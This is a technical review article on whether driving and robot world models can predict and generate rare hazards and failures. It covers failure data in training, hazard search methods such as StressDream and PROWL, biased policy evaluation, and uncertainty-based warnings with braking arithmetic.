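$$1\times\frac{10^{-6}}{0.41/0.59} \approx 1.4\times10^{-6}.$$

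The real probability would be about one in 700,000, assuming crash clips and ordinary clips each look the same on the road as in training. A developer would have to make this correction before using the model's frequencies as probabilities. The researchers generated only one video per scene, so they could not measure calibration.

The predictions are far more useful when there is already reason to expect danger. Suppose another program has flagged a scene in which collisions happen 1% of the time. With 86% recall and an 8% false-collision rate, a predicted collision raises the probability to about 10%. If a collision counts as 100 and braking as 5, as in the earlier examples, the car should brake whenever the probability is above 5%, so it should brake here. But the false-collision rate could be higher in such scenes, because the test clips were uneventful and a near miss looks much more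 like a crash. The researchers did not measure how often the model turns near misses into collisions.

### Choosing between two paths

To find out whether better predictions lead to better choices, the researchers gave each world model two possible paths for the car. The model generated a video for each, and a program found the road users in the video and estimated their distance from the car. It then scored the path by

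$$R = S\,\frac{5M + 5P + 2C}{12},$$

where $M$ measures the safety margin, $P$ progress and $C$ comfort, each from 0 to 1. The factor $S$ is 1 unless someone comes within half a metre of the car. If that happens after $t$ seconds, $S$ is $t/8$, so a near-contact after one second cuts the score to an eighth. The predictions also affect $P$. If the video of the car carrying on as before shows danger, $P$ rewards slowing down instead of moving forward.

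The first test used 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM. Two driving policies each proposed a path, and the researchers chose scenes in which one path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. Paths chosen using Vista scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen using the neutral model scored 0.783. Always picking the better path would have scored 0.959. These averages imply that Vista picked the better path in roughly 58–66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77–82%. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the test used only scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded.

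They then used images from a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy, which a person pulled across the road on a cart. A safety operator drove the van in all six trials. From each trial, the researchers chose five frames from before the dummy started to cross and five from when the operator was braking for it. The world models only ranked braking against driving on and did not control the van. The operator's action counted as correct.

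Before the crossing, Vista selected driving on in all 30 frames and the neutral model did so in 27. During the crossing, Vista selected braking in only nine of 30 frames, while the neutral model did so in all 30. The neutral model's three errors all came in the last frame before the dummy moved, when braking early would have done little harm. In one crossing scene, the neutral model scored braking at 0.98 and driving on at 0.06, while Vista scored them at 0.59 and 0.75.

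The researchers did not fine-tune the model on footage from either test. The path for driving on past the dummy also contained no trace of an impact, so the model can predict danger without that clue. But frames from the same trial are very similar, and six successes in six trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39%. The van was also moving at only 2 to 4 metres per second. Comparing two paths takes about 46 seconds of computing, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

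### How many failures to mix in

*AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had described the same optimism in models that predict which parts of the space around a car are occupied, rather than video. Such a model might leave a pedestrian out of its prediction when given a path that led into them, or predict asphalt in place of grass when given a path across a lawn.

*AD-R1* (2026) created artificial failures from recorded drives. A program replaced the car's path with one leading off the road, into a wall or into another vehicle, then recalculated where everything would be relative to the car. The paper's supplement reports results for different shares of these failures in the training data. In the table, the overlap columns give the percentage overlap between predicted and true occupied space on dangerous paths. The last column gives a driving policy's NAVSIM score, out of 100, after further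 training in the world model.

| Artificial failures in training | Overlap near the car's path | Overlap in the whole scene | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 21.0 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 38.1 | 35.4 | 88.2 |
| 20% | 45.9 | 40.2 | 89.8 |
| 50% | 46.1 | 38.5 | 87.4 |

Most of the gain came from the first 10%. Going from 20% to 50% hardly improved the prediction of danger, and the other two scores fell. The policy DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 before this training and 89.8 after training with the 20% mixture. Training in a world model that had seen no failures apparently made it drive worse than before.

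These figures suggest that the neutral model's 41% share may be higher than necessary, but the best share could differ for video of real accidents. The artificial failures are also crude because only the car's path changes, so nobody else reacts and nothing bends or breaks. The test scenes contain the same kind of artificial failure, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be for real crashes.

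### What failure data do for robots

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports that existing robot models predicted 100 failed attempts by real robots less well than 100 successful ones. Researchers can produce robot failures on purpose, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the training data from those of the loss function.

Zhao and colleagues made that comparison with the same data and training budget. Their extra loss for objects and contact areas resembles the box loss but is much stronger. It averages the error over those areas separately, so they count equally however few pixels they cover. Even so, Cosmos 3 Nano improved mainly because of the new data, and the two added objectives lowered its error for moving objects by only a further 4.4%. For another model, LingBot-VA, the data reduced the error by 25.8% and the objectives did not reduce it further. But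 with a quarter of the data, the objectives reduced Cosmos 3 Nano's error by 6.1%, so weighting may matter more when examples are scarce, as real accidents are.

Another test measured how well the model could tell two actions apart, using the error in its predicted difference between their outcomes. Each of 100 pairs of recordings began with the same image but continued with different movements, such as one that lifted a marker and one that let it slip. Before the new training, Cosmos 3 Nano's error was 7.35, worse than the 6.06 that results from predicting no change in either case. Training on the failure data reduced the error to 4.34, and the added objectives reduced it further to 4.17.

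In experiments by Xu and colleagues, showing a model its existing failures more often hardly reduced its optimism, while adding altered demonstrations roughly halved it. Some of the altered demonstrations still succeeded. Including these increased the average margin by which the model scored successful actions above failing ones from 0.15 to 0.28. When the researchers labelled every altered demonstration a failure, the model's scores for successful actions collapsed too. This suggests that driving models should be trained on near misses as well as crashes, so that they can learn what separates the two.

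Better prediction of failure did not reliably improve the robot's behaviour. In simulated kitchens, Xu and colleagues trained a network that both predicts outcomes and chooses actions. After 5,000 training steps with failed grasps included, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, seemingly in part because it had learned to imitate the failed actions. When the researchers stopped training it to reproduce them, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed a double door in all 30 attempts, up from 23.

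Keeping the world model separate from the policy avoids this problem. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts at pushing a block to a target to the training data. A policy trained to imitate the recordings got worse, falling from 15.1% success to 13.6%. A policy that practised inside a world model trained on the same failures improved from 17.3% to 18.5% on average, though this gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

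### Sending an agent to find the model's mistakes

A developer can also search for the situations that a model predicts badly. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, did this in the video game Minecraft. They first trained a diffusion world model on recordings of people looking for a cave. Then they repeated the following steps:

1. A policy that had learned to play from human video plays the game for a while.
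2. The world model predicts what the same actions would lead to, and a program compares the prediction with the real game.
3. The policy receives a reward for finding large errors, and the program stores the 256 most useful episodes.
4. At intervals, the world model trains on an equal mixture of stored episodes and the original recordings, and the program scores the stored episodes again.

The new scores give less priority to episodes the model has learned to predict. Including the original recordings helps keep the model from forgetting ordinary play.

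An agent that earns rewards only for errors can find useless ones, so the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\text{score}(\tau)\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ is an episode and the second term is a penalty for playing differently from the original policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When $c$ was 0.5, the agent learned to swing the camera around wildly. This produced large errors but taught the world model little of use. With $c$ at 1.0 or 1.5, the agent stayed closer to normal play and found mistakes from which the model could learn.

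Güzel and colleagues also trained a version for just as long on episodes from the original policy, to separate the benefit of the search from that of extra training. The table shows the error in predicted motion, in pixels, on 300 human recordings of three new tasks.

| Recordings | Before extra training | Extra training, original policy | Extra training, error-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
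| Hardest 10% | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra training. The search lowered the error by a further 4% overall and 7% on the hardest recordings. It also lowered the motion error by up to 8.9% on episodes that other error-seeking agents had found. The results on the new tasks and on the other agents' episodes come from models with different settings. Güzel and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so some of these small differences could be due to chance.

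Like Hansen and Wang's curiosity-driven data collection, the search would have to run in a simulator when applied to cars, and it ignores harm. A spinning camera can produce a larger error than a fall into lava, and the agent then gets a larger reward for finding it. To find rare hazards this way, a developer would have to weight each error by the harm that could follow.

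## Whether world models can generate the rare events that agents need

Accident footage contains only the accidents that somebody filmed. A more optimistic view is that a world model can generate the missing cases. A model first trained on a very broad collection of video has learned from floods, animals and falling objects that no fleet of test cars has recorded, and developers can then place these on any road.

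### Floods and elephants that no fleet has met

Waymo makes the strongest case for this view. By February 2026 its robotaxis had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. By the rule of three, an event that never happened in that distance could still happen as often as once every 67 million miles. At that rate, the current fleet, with each car driving 200 miles a day, would encounter it about every two and a half months. That is often enough to matter, even though the cars would not record enough examples of it.

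According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from footage collected by the developer's own cars. Waymo started with Genie 3, which Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a street on fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof.

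Engineers can also control what happens in the simulation. They can change the weather or create a whole scene with a text prompt, and use a layout tool to place other road users and set the traffic lights. They can send the simulated car along a route that the real car never took. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images tend to break down on such routes because nobody recorded the view from them, whereas a generative model can fill in the missing view. Waymo's model can also convert an ordinary dashcam or phone video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. This could be valuable for simulating hazards that really happened, although Waymo's published examples are uneventful drives in places such as Norway and Death Valley.

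In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe a further control. While a simulation is running, the user can type in an event, such as a change of weather or a new character, and the model adds it. They present this as a way to give agents more "what if" situations to learn from.

Hansen and Wang found that a broadly trained tokenizer could handle unfamiliar scenes without fine-tuning. This is independent evidence that broad training helps, at least with appearance.

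### What the demonstrations leave unmeasured

Waymo published selected videos but no measurements. It does not report how often the generated vehicles move like real ones, how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar of similar scenes, how likely the model is to produce each event, or whether the generated scenes made its cars safer.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 cannot yet accurately model complex interactions between several independent agents. Many crashes involve problems of interaction, such as two drivers who each expect the other to give way. Broad video should help a lot with events like an elephant standing in the road, where the problem is mainly one of appearance. Waymo's further training may have improved on Genie 3's modeling of interactions, but Waymo gives no figures.

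Hadsell and colleagues describe the newer Genie 4 as having advanced physics and natural human motion. But Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). If an obstacle changes shape as the simulated car approaches it, the simulation is a poor test of braking.

Being able to generate a type of event also doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. Waymo showed its simulated flooded cul-de-sac in February, and in April one of its robotaxis detected deep water on a real road and drove into it. Nobody outside the company knows whether engineers had tested the software on generated floods, so the incident isn't evidence that the simulator failed. Rivers reports that the November recalls covered an even more ordinary situation, in which some cars did not stay stopped when police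 officers signalled to them by hand.

Vincent concludes from the earlier recalls that developers should worry less about how many rare scenes a world model can generate and more about how quickly they can turn real failures into training and test material. Mobileye has built a simulator, Genario, for this purpose. According to *解析长尾挑战* (2026), an account of Mobileye's methods on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, Genario is used once Meteor has confirmed a recurring failure and its likely cause. If the driving system fails to detect low, dark objects on the road, for example, Genario recreates such a scene synthetically, then varies the object's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather.

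Genario therefore generates scenes that the driving system is known to handle badly, whereas training on a tornado scene may add nothing it needs. The drawback is that the method starts from a failure that has already occurred. Mobileye intends the synthetic scenes to supplement real footage, not replace it, and the account includes no results.

An engineer can also use the controls in Wayve's GAIA-2 to stage an unusual encounter. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026) announces further models, which NVIDIA released in November. Because these models are open, outside researchers can measure what company demonstrations don't show.

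### Three tests for a generated hazard

If a simulator generates a flooded road, the water has to look realistic in the car's sensor data. If generated water always has a slightly smeared texture, a driving policy may learn to brake for the smear and then drive into real water because it lacks the smear.

The flood also has to obey physics. Deep water should slow the car, stall it or lift it off the road. If the generated car crosses at 40 mph without harm, a policy trained in this simulation learns that crossing saves time. Wu and colleagues distinguish obeying physics from looking smooth and convincing. A lorry that shrinks a little in every frame is physically impossible, but it can look fine from one frame to the next.

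Finally, the probabilities have to be right, including how often a car meets a flood and how often the water is deep when it looks the way it does in the video.

Training can tolerate an error in how often floods occur. For a scene $x$, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost,

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid x, a],$$

and this does not depend on how often $x$ comes up. Developers can therefore show the policy a thousand times more floods than it will ever meet, as long as the floods look real and the consequences of each action are correct. In practice a network has limited capacity, and too many floods could make it worse at ordinary driving, but developers can adjust the mixture.

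An estimate of risk is different, because it adds up the scenes in proportion to their frequency:

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\, P(\text{crash} \mid x).$$

Suppose the car drives into deep water in 20 of 1,000 generated floods. That would mean one such accident every 5 million miles if the car meets a flood every 100,000 miles, but one every 50 million if it meets a flood every million miles. Running more simulations will not show how often the car meets a flood. A developer could take that frequency from weather records or the fleet's own logs, and would then need the world model only to simulate what happens in each flood.

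Training needs correct odds when scenes that look the same can end differently. If a child at the kerb runs into the road in half of the generated videos but only 2% of real cases, a policy trained on those videos will learn to brake for every child at a kerb. The video generators tested in CaliBench could not reliably reproduce the odds of a die roll, so developers should measure a generator's probabilities before relying on them.

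### Cutting a carrot with a sponge

The physics of a generated rare road event is hard to check because there is usually no real recording of the same event to compare it with. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on household tools, where people can easily judge what should happen. Its benchmark, Tailor-Bench, has 80 tasks, such as driving in a nail. Each task comes with one regular tool, two unconventional tools that would work, and two that could not. For example, a hardcover book can crack a walnut, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. A model that has learned only which tools usually go with which tasks, such as knives with carrots, should do well with the regular tools and badly with the rest.

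This gives 400 pairs of task and tool. Li and colleagues wrote four prompts for each pair, two for image generators and two for video generators, or 1,600 in all. For each type of generator, they asked what would happen in one prompt, and in the other they described the correct outcome and asked the model to show it. Three people checked whether each result had the right objects with the right properties (instruction adherence) and whether the tool had the right effect (interaction accuracy). They also rated physical realism and picture quality from 0 to 5.

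The table averages the human ratings of four video models, HunyuanVideo-1.5, Wan-2.2, Sora-2 and Veo-3.1, for the prompts that did not reveal the outcome.

| Rating | Regular tool | Unconventional tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction adherence | 67% | 45% | 35% |
| Interaction accuracy | 63% | 40% | 34% |
| Physical realism (0–5) | 2.95 | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Picture quality (0–5) | 3.45 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

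All four models got worse when the tool was unfamiliar. Sora-2 had the highest interaction accuracy with impossible tools, at 45%, but it had scored 86% for physical accuracy on an earlier benchmark of common interactions. With impossible tools, the models often showed the task succeeding anyway. In one example, a walnut cracks without any visible force while a soft tool touches it. A robot that planned with such a model would make the same mistake as one that expects every grasp to succeed.

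Li and colleagues conclude that the models are weakest at showing how objects interact, since interaction accuracy and physical realism fell the most. The human ratings of the video models support only part of this conclusion. From regular to impossible tools, physical realism fell by 28%, barely more than the 25% fall in picture quality. Instruction adherence fell by 48%, slightly more than interaction accuracy. Many videos therefore failed regardless of their physics, because the requested tool was missing or had the wrong properties.

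Describing the correct outcome barely changed the video models' average interaction accuracy, which stayed at about 39% with unconventional tools and rose from 34% to 36% with impossible ones. Developers usually request hazards in words, so an engineer who asks for a ladder that falls off a van and slides under the car may get a convincing ladder that does something else.

Tailor-Bench doesn't include roads, and none of the models it tests takes a vehicle's or robot's actions as input. Li and colleagues also assumed that the unconventional pairings are rare in the training videos, but didn't count them. Some pairings may be harder to generate however common they are. Still, the results are a reason to check the physics of a generated hazard even when the scene looks good.

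### Searching the noise for a collision

A model may be able to generate an event and still almost never do so. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for such events instead of waiting for them to come up by chance. Once the past frames $o^{\text{hist}}$ and the planned actions $a$ are fixed, the video $o$ from their diffusion models depends only on the starting noise $\epsilon$:

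$$o = f_\theta(\epsilon,\, o^{\text{hist}},\, a).$$

To find a future with a collision, one can therefore look for noise that produces it. StressDream does this in steps:

1. It draws random noise, and the world model generates a video from it.
2. A vision-language model watches the video and answers a question such as whether the car hits another vehicle. The score is $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$.
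3. The program calculates which small change to the video would raise the score most, and changes the noise in that direction. This is an approximation, which avoids working backwards through all 50 denoising steps.
4. It also corrects the noise so that it still resembles ordinary random noise.
5. The world model generates a new video, and the process repeats, 20 times for driving and 10 times for robots.

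The correction is necessary because a diffusion model has trained only on ordinary noise and can produce nonsense from anything else. Vista, the driving model in these experiments, starts from 921,600 random numbers. Treated as a vector, these numbers almost always have a length within two or three units of $\sqrt{921{,}600} = 960$. StressDream penalises noise of any other length, as well as noise whose numbers are correlated or form a pattern across the picture.

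Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated car that steers the wrong way 20% of the time. They knew the car's true dynamics, so they could work out which of 5,000 action sequences might take it into a forbidden circle. StressDream found most of these with few false alarms, while ten random samples often missed them. Without the correction, StressDream also generated impossible failures. On a measure of distance from the training data, the generated images scored 167 for random samples, 172 for StressDream, and 697 for StressDream without the correction.

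### Five driving events, 20 steps against 40 samples

Seo and colleagues first fine-tuned Vista on varied driving footage, including collisions. They compared StressDream with random sampling on five examples of what they call long-tailed driving events, including a crossing pedestrian, a changing traffic light and a collision. For each example, they compared the best of 40 random videos with the result of 20 optimisation steps. Google's AI model Gemini rated how well each video matched the description of the event. StressDream scored higher, although it generated half as many videos.

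Five examples are very few, and a traffic light that changes is not a rare hazard. The test also gives little evidence of how rare an event StressDream can find. Even if an event appeared in none of the 40 random videos, its probability in the model could be as high as 7%. A search that finds such events might miss one with a probability of one in 10,000. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a local refinement, because the noise ends up much closer to its starting point than two random draws are to each other. The method may therefore miss a very different accident that another starting point would have led to.

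The video models are also slow. They take up to several minutes to generate each video, so 20 steps at three minutes each would take an hour. That is acceptable for testing software in advance but too slow for a car to use while driving.

StressDream works by finding events that the model can already generate but that random sampling seldom produces. Seo and colleagues could not steer the original Vista, which had not trained on collisions, into generating one, and in one example the other vehicle vanished instead. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from the fine-tuned version. Steering therefore can't replace accident footage in the training data.

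This result also bears on the optimistic view, because Vista builds on Stable Video Diffusion and so had broad training before it was trained on driving. Either the broad training contained too few crashes, or the later training on uneventful driving made the model stop producing them. Genie 3 is a far more capable starting point, but Waymo also trained it further for driving. Showing that it can still generate rare events after that step requires testing each type of event, not just producing a few striking videos.

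### Possible is not the same as likely

Seo and colleagues call a generated outcome plausible if it falls within the world model's distribution, but they warn that such an outcome may not be physically plausible. If the model has learned that cars can pass through each other, StressDream can find a video in which they do.

The correction to the noise also doesn't ensure that the event is likely, even under the model's own probabilities. Suppose a collision occurs only if one particular number among Vista's 921,600 random numbers is above 6. The chance of that is about one in a billion. But changing that number from an ordinary value to 6 alters the vector's length by only about 0.02, far less than the length varies between random draws. The noise still looks ordinary, so StressDream can present both this collision and one that happens 5% of the time as plausible.

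The same is true of the test with the simulated car. Seo and colleagues counted an action sequence as dangerous if any combination of steering errors could take the car into the circle. Ten errors in a row have a probability of $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, but a sequence that needs all ten to enter the circle counted the same as a sequence that needs one.

Importance sampling, a separate calculation, could recover the model's probability of the collision. It draws the critical number $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian centred on 6 instead of a standard Gaussian, so that about half the draws cause the collision. To correct for this shift, each draw that causes the collision gets a weight of $e^{18-6\epsilon}$, and the others get zero. The average weight over all draws is the original one in a billion. The method is harder to use when the collision depends on thousands of numbers at once,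 and it yields only the probability in the model, which may differ greatly from the probability on the road.

StressDream is therefore useful for finding failures that deserve attention, but not for judging how much attention each deserves. A planner that rejected every action for which StressDream found a collision might never drive past a pedestrian, because almost any pedestrian could step into the road.

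### Whether policies trained this way do better

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from StressDream's robot experiments. Seo and colleagues used Ctrl-World, a world model for robot arms, on six tasks, including stacking blocks, pouring coffee beans and moving an open bag of sweets. They first fine-tuned it on successes and failures recorded by human operators. They then gave it the actions from 100 real failed attempts. It showed a failure for 54% of them without steering and 94% with steering.

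It also showed failures for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, since a risky movement can succeed by luck, and many of the flagged movements looked risky. There is some evidence that the steering is selective. It made coffee beans spill from an open bag, but not coffee beans from a closed bag or sticky sweets from an open one.

They then used the generated failures to improve a policy. For each of 40 successful demonstrations per task, they used StressDream to search for a failure. In training, they gave the demonstrations that could be steered to failure a tenth of the weight of the others. The resulting policy succeeded in 71% of attempts on real robots, compared with 39% for a policy trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. With 20 attempts per task for each policy, the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

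The generated failures only helped to select safer demonstrations and were never used to train the policy, so errors in how the beans spilled mattered less than they would in training video. This is an easier use of generated hazards than the one Waymo and Mobileye have in mind. The study also didn't compare this method with having a person judge which demonstrations were risky, which might have worked as well without a world model.

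There is less evidence for driving. In *AD-R1*, artificial failures added 1.7 points on NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real roads but does not measure how a policy handles real accidents. A direct test would train one policy with generated hazards and another with the same number of generated ordinary scenes, then compare them on recorded hazards that neither the policies nor the world model had seen. Without the second policy, a benefit from any extra video could be mistaken for a benefit from the hazards.

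## What a missed hazard does to a robot or vehicle, and whether it can be noticed in time

A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it favours any action whose danger the model has missed. Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped delivery van, and its planner deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 100 for a collision. The training footage contains few fast, close passes, so the model fails to predict that somebody may step out from in front of the van.

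| Option | Delay | Real collision risk | Predicted risk | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 s | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Pass slowly, wide gap | 5 s | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Pass fast, wide gap | 3 s | 4% | 4% | 7 | 7 |
| Pass fast, close to the van | 2 s | 20% | 0% | 22 | 2 |

The model is right about three of the four options, but the planner chooses the close pass, which is by far the worst. An error in the opposite direction does much less damage. If the model had wrongly predicted a 20% risk for the slow pass and been right about the rest, the planner would have taken the fast pass with a wide gap and scored 1.5 points worse.

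Wang and colleagues note that optimisation tends to favour over-optimistic predictions. A more thorough search can make this worse. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate plans are dangerous but quicker than the rest, and the model misses each danger 10% of the time, independently. The chance that it misses at least one is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, and whenever it does, the planner will choose a dangerous plan. With 50 dangerous plans among 1,000, the chance is 99.5%. If the misses have a common cause, such as a pedestrian missing from the latent, the model misses all the dangers in 10% of scenes, however many plans the planner compares.

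Making a model less optimistic doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit when they used their less optimistic robot model to choose among several plans.

### Practising where the hazard is too rare

A policy trained inside the model learns only from the penalties in the model's predicted rollouts. In the van example, the penalty is 5.5 points for the slow pass and 2 points plus 100 times the collision risk for the close pass. Training therefore favours the close pass if the model generates a collision in fewer than 3.5% of practice runs. The real rate is 20%, so the policy can learn the wrong habit even when the model generates some collisions, if it generates them about six times too rarely.

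*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows an extreme case with a simulated car that has to stay out of two zones. The training images never showed the car inside one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the image. A policy trained in this model would learn that entering the zone is harmless.

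### Test scores that hide failures

When a robot policy is tested in a world model instead of on a real workbench, its score rises each time the model shows a success where the real robot would have failed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two world models with real robots, using three policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. Both world models tended to make the tasks easier than they really were, but the size of this bias is uncertain because each policy had only five real attempts per task.

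*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* provides the most favourable evidence. Its model, HF-WM, estimated the success rates of six policies, each run in 90 real sessions, and the estimates correlated with the real rates at 0.983. However, HF-WM was given the actions from those sessions, so this was not a closed-loop test, in which the policies would have to react to generated images.

The correlation can also be high when a model's predictions have a large bias. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and a model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that an evaluator should preserve the policies' ranking, success rates and risk profile, but its central measure is this correlation, which can't detect an overall bias or show which failures are missing.

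When a world model predicts success too often, it inflates the scores of weak policies the most, because they fail more often. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared a world model's predictions for 240 action sequences with their outcomes in a simulator. The fitted line for the baseline model was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate and $y$ the predicted one. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. The baseline often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports the same pattern for two other world models, also compared with a simulator.

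Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, examined how policies fail as well as how often. The type of failure matters because a robot that drops a cloth needs a better grip, while one that reaches for the wrong object needs better planning. On a set of two-armed tasks, seven world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply lowered a policy's success rate in the simulator. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases on those tasks. This result is particularly relevant to hazards because testers need to know which conditions make a reliable policy unreliable.

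Such a bias can matter even when the world model ranks policies correctly. Suppose policy A fails in 10% of real trials and policy B in 1%, and the world model shows four in five of those failures as successes. The measured failure rates are then 2% and 0.2%. B still looks ten times better, but a developer who requires a failure rate below 3% would release both.

### Surprise, disagreement and calibrated thresholds

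An agent may still be able to detect when its model's predictions are unreliable, even if the model has missed the hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy propose using the model's uncertainty as "a proxy for identifying unseen potential hazards".

Surprise compares what the model expected with what the sensors then show. Many world models produce one distribution over the next latent from the past alone, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, and another after encoding the new observation $x_t$, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. Surprise is the divergence between them:

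$$D\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

If the model gave a pedestrian in the road a probability of 1% and the new image raises that to 99%, the surprise is about 4.5. If the model had started at 50%, the surprise would be about 0.6. The formula includes $x_t$, the new image, so an agent can't calculate surprise until the image has arrived.

Disagreement is available in advance. Seo and colleagues train several small networks to predict the next latent from the same data, with different starting parameters. Their measure is

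$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ measures the spread of a distribution. For the cyclist approaching a traffic island, suppose that every network gives left and right a 50% chance each. The combined prediction is uncertain, but so is each network's, and $u$ is zero. If half the networks are sure of left and half are sure of right, $u$ is large. The measure thus separates a future that is really open from a situation on which the networks have too little data to agree. Drawing several videos from one diffusion model with different noise, as in one of Hansen and Wang's failure signals, doesn't make this distinction.

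An agent also needs an uncertainty threshold at which to act. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction. They take recordings held back from training, score each by the uncertainty of the model's predictions on it, and sort the scores. With 100 recordings and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, and a new recording of the same kind will exceed it at most 5% of the time. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it can't guarantee that unfamiliar dangers will exceed the threshold, because there are no examples of them to use in setting it.

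### Treating surprise as a sensor fault

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, CVPR Findings 2026) uses surprise to protect an agent from faulty sensors. If surprise is abnormally high, the program looks for a combination of sensors that produces less of it and ignores the others. Randomly removing sensors during training prepares the model for this.

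For an agent with one sensor, the program measures how badly the model reconstructs the current image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the program tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the error is still too high, the agent relies on the model's prediction until a usable image arrives.

In driving and navigation simulators, these methods performed better than the alternatives under glare, blocked views, image noise and other faults. The researchers also tested the single-sensor method on a video generator, Cosmos Predict 2.5, using corrupted video of a robot pouring. Rejecting bad frames raised an average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. This suggests the check works on a large video model, but the score measures picture quality and smoothness, not whether the model predicts a spill.

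None of these tests involved a surprising but real hazard. A child who runs into the road also produces high surprise, but the right response is to trust the sensor. If the camera shows the child before the lidar does, the least surprising combination of sensors may exclude the camera. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot know in advance what is noise and what is information. They suggest that a policy could respond to rejected data by pulling over, which would be sensible whether the data was noise or a real hazard.

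### Confident errors and late warnings

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested whether disagreement among networks gives a warning when a world model is wrong. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the warning threshold until the car crashed. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction.

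Cao and Bansal's own method uses the error that the agent observes while driving,

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert,$$

the distance between the predicted latent $\hat z_t$ and the latent $z_t$ that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors set the size of a region around the next prediction. The program then judges an action by the least safe latent in that region instead of by the prediction alone. In the slippery zone the error rose at once, the region grew, and the car steered away from the obstacle in time.

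They also tested the method on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they gave the model delayed images, the best competing method rescued only half as many of the throws that would otherwise have failed as theirs did. But disagreement also rescued many sudden, forceful throws. In a simulated task with deliberately mismatched models, it gave the lowest failure rate, but the robot often stalled.

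Cao and Bansal call their method "reactive". It worked for the car because the slippery zone came before the obstacle. But a child who steps out from behind a van may produce no error until the child is in view. If the encoder then leaves the child out of the new latent, the prediction matches the observation, so both the surprise and the error stay low.

### A braking example

Whether a late warning is enough depends on the car's speed. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before it brakes and a deceleration $a$, stops in a distance of

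$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a child appears 19 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road. Cao and Bansal's monitor ran on the robot arm at 15 images a second and took about 0.04 seconds to compute each step. Assume the same timing for the car, and another 0.2 seconds for the brakes to engage. The delay is up to 0.31 seconds if the monitor triggers braking after one surprising image, and up to 0.44 seconds if it waits for three to avoid false alarms. The table also includes a slower response of one second.

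| Speed | Delay | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.31 s | 18.1 m | Stops 0.9 m short |
| 50 km/h | 0.44 s | 19.9 m | Hits the child at 13 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 1 s | 27.7 m | Hits the child at 40 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 1 s | 13.3 m | Stops 5.7 m short |

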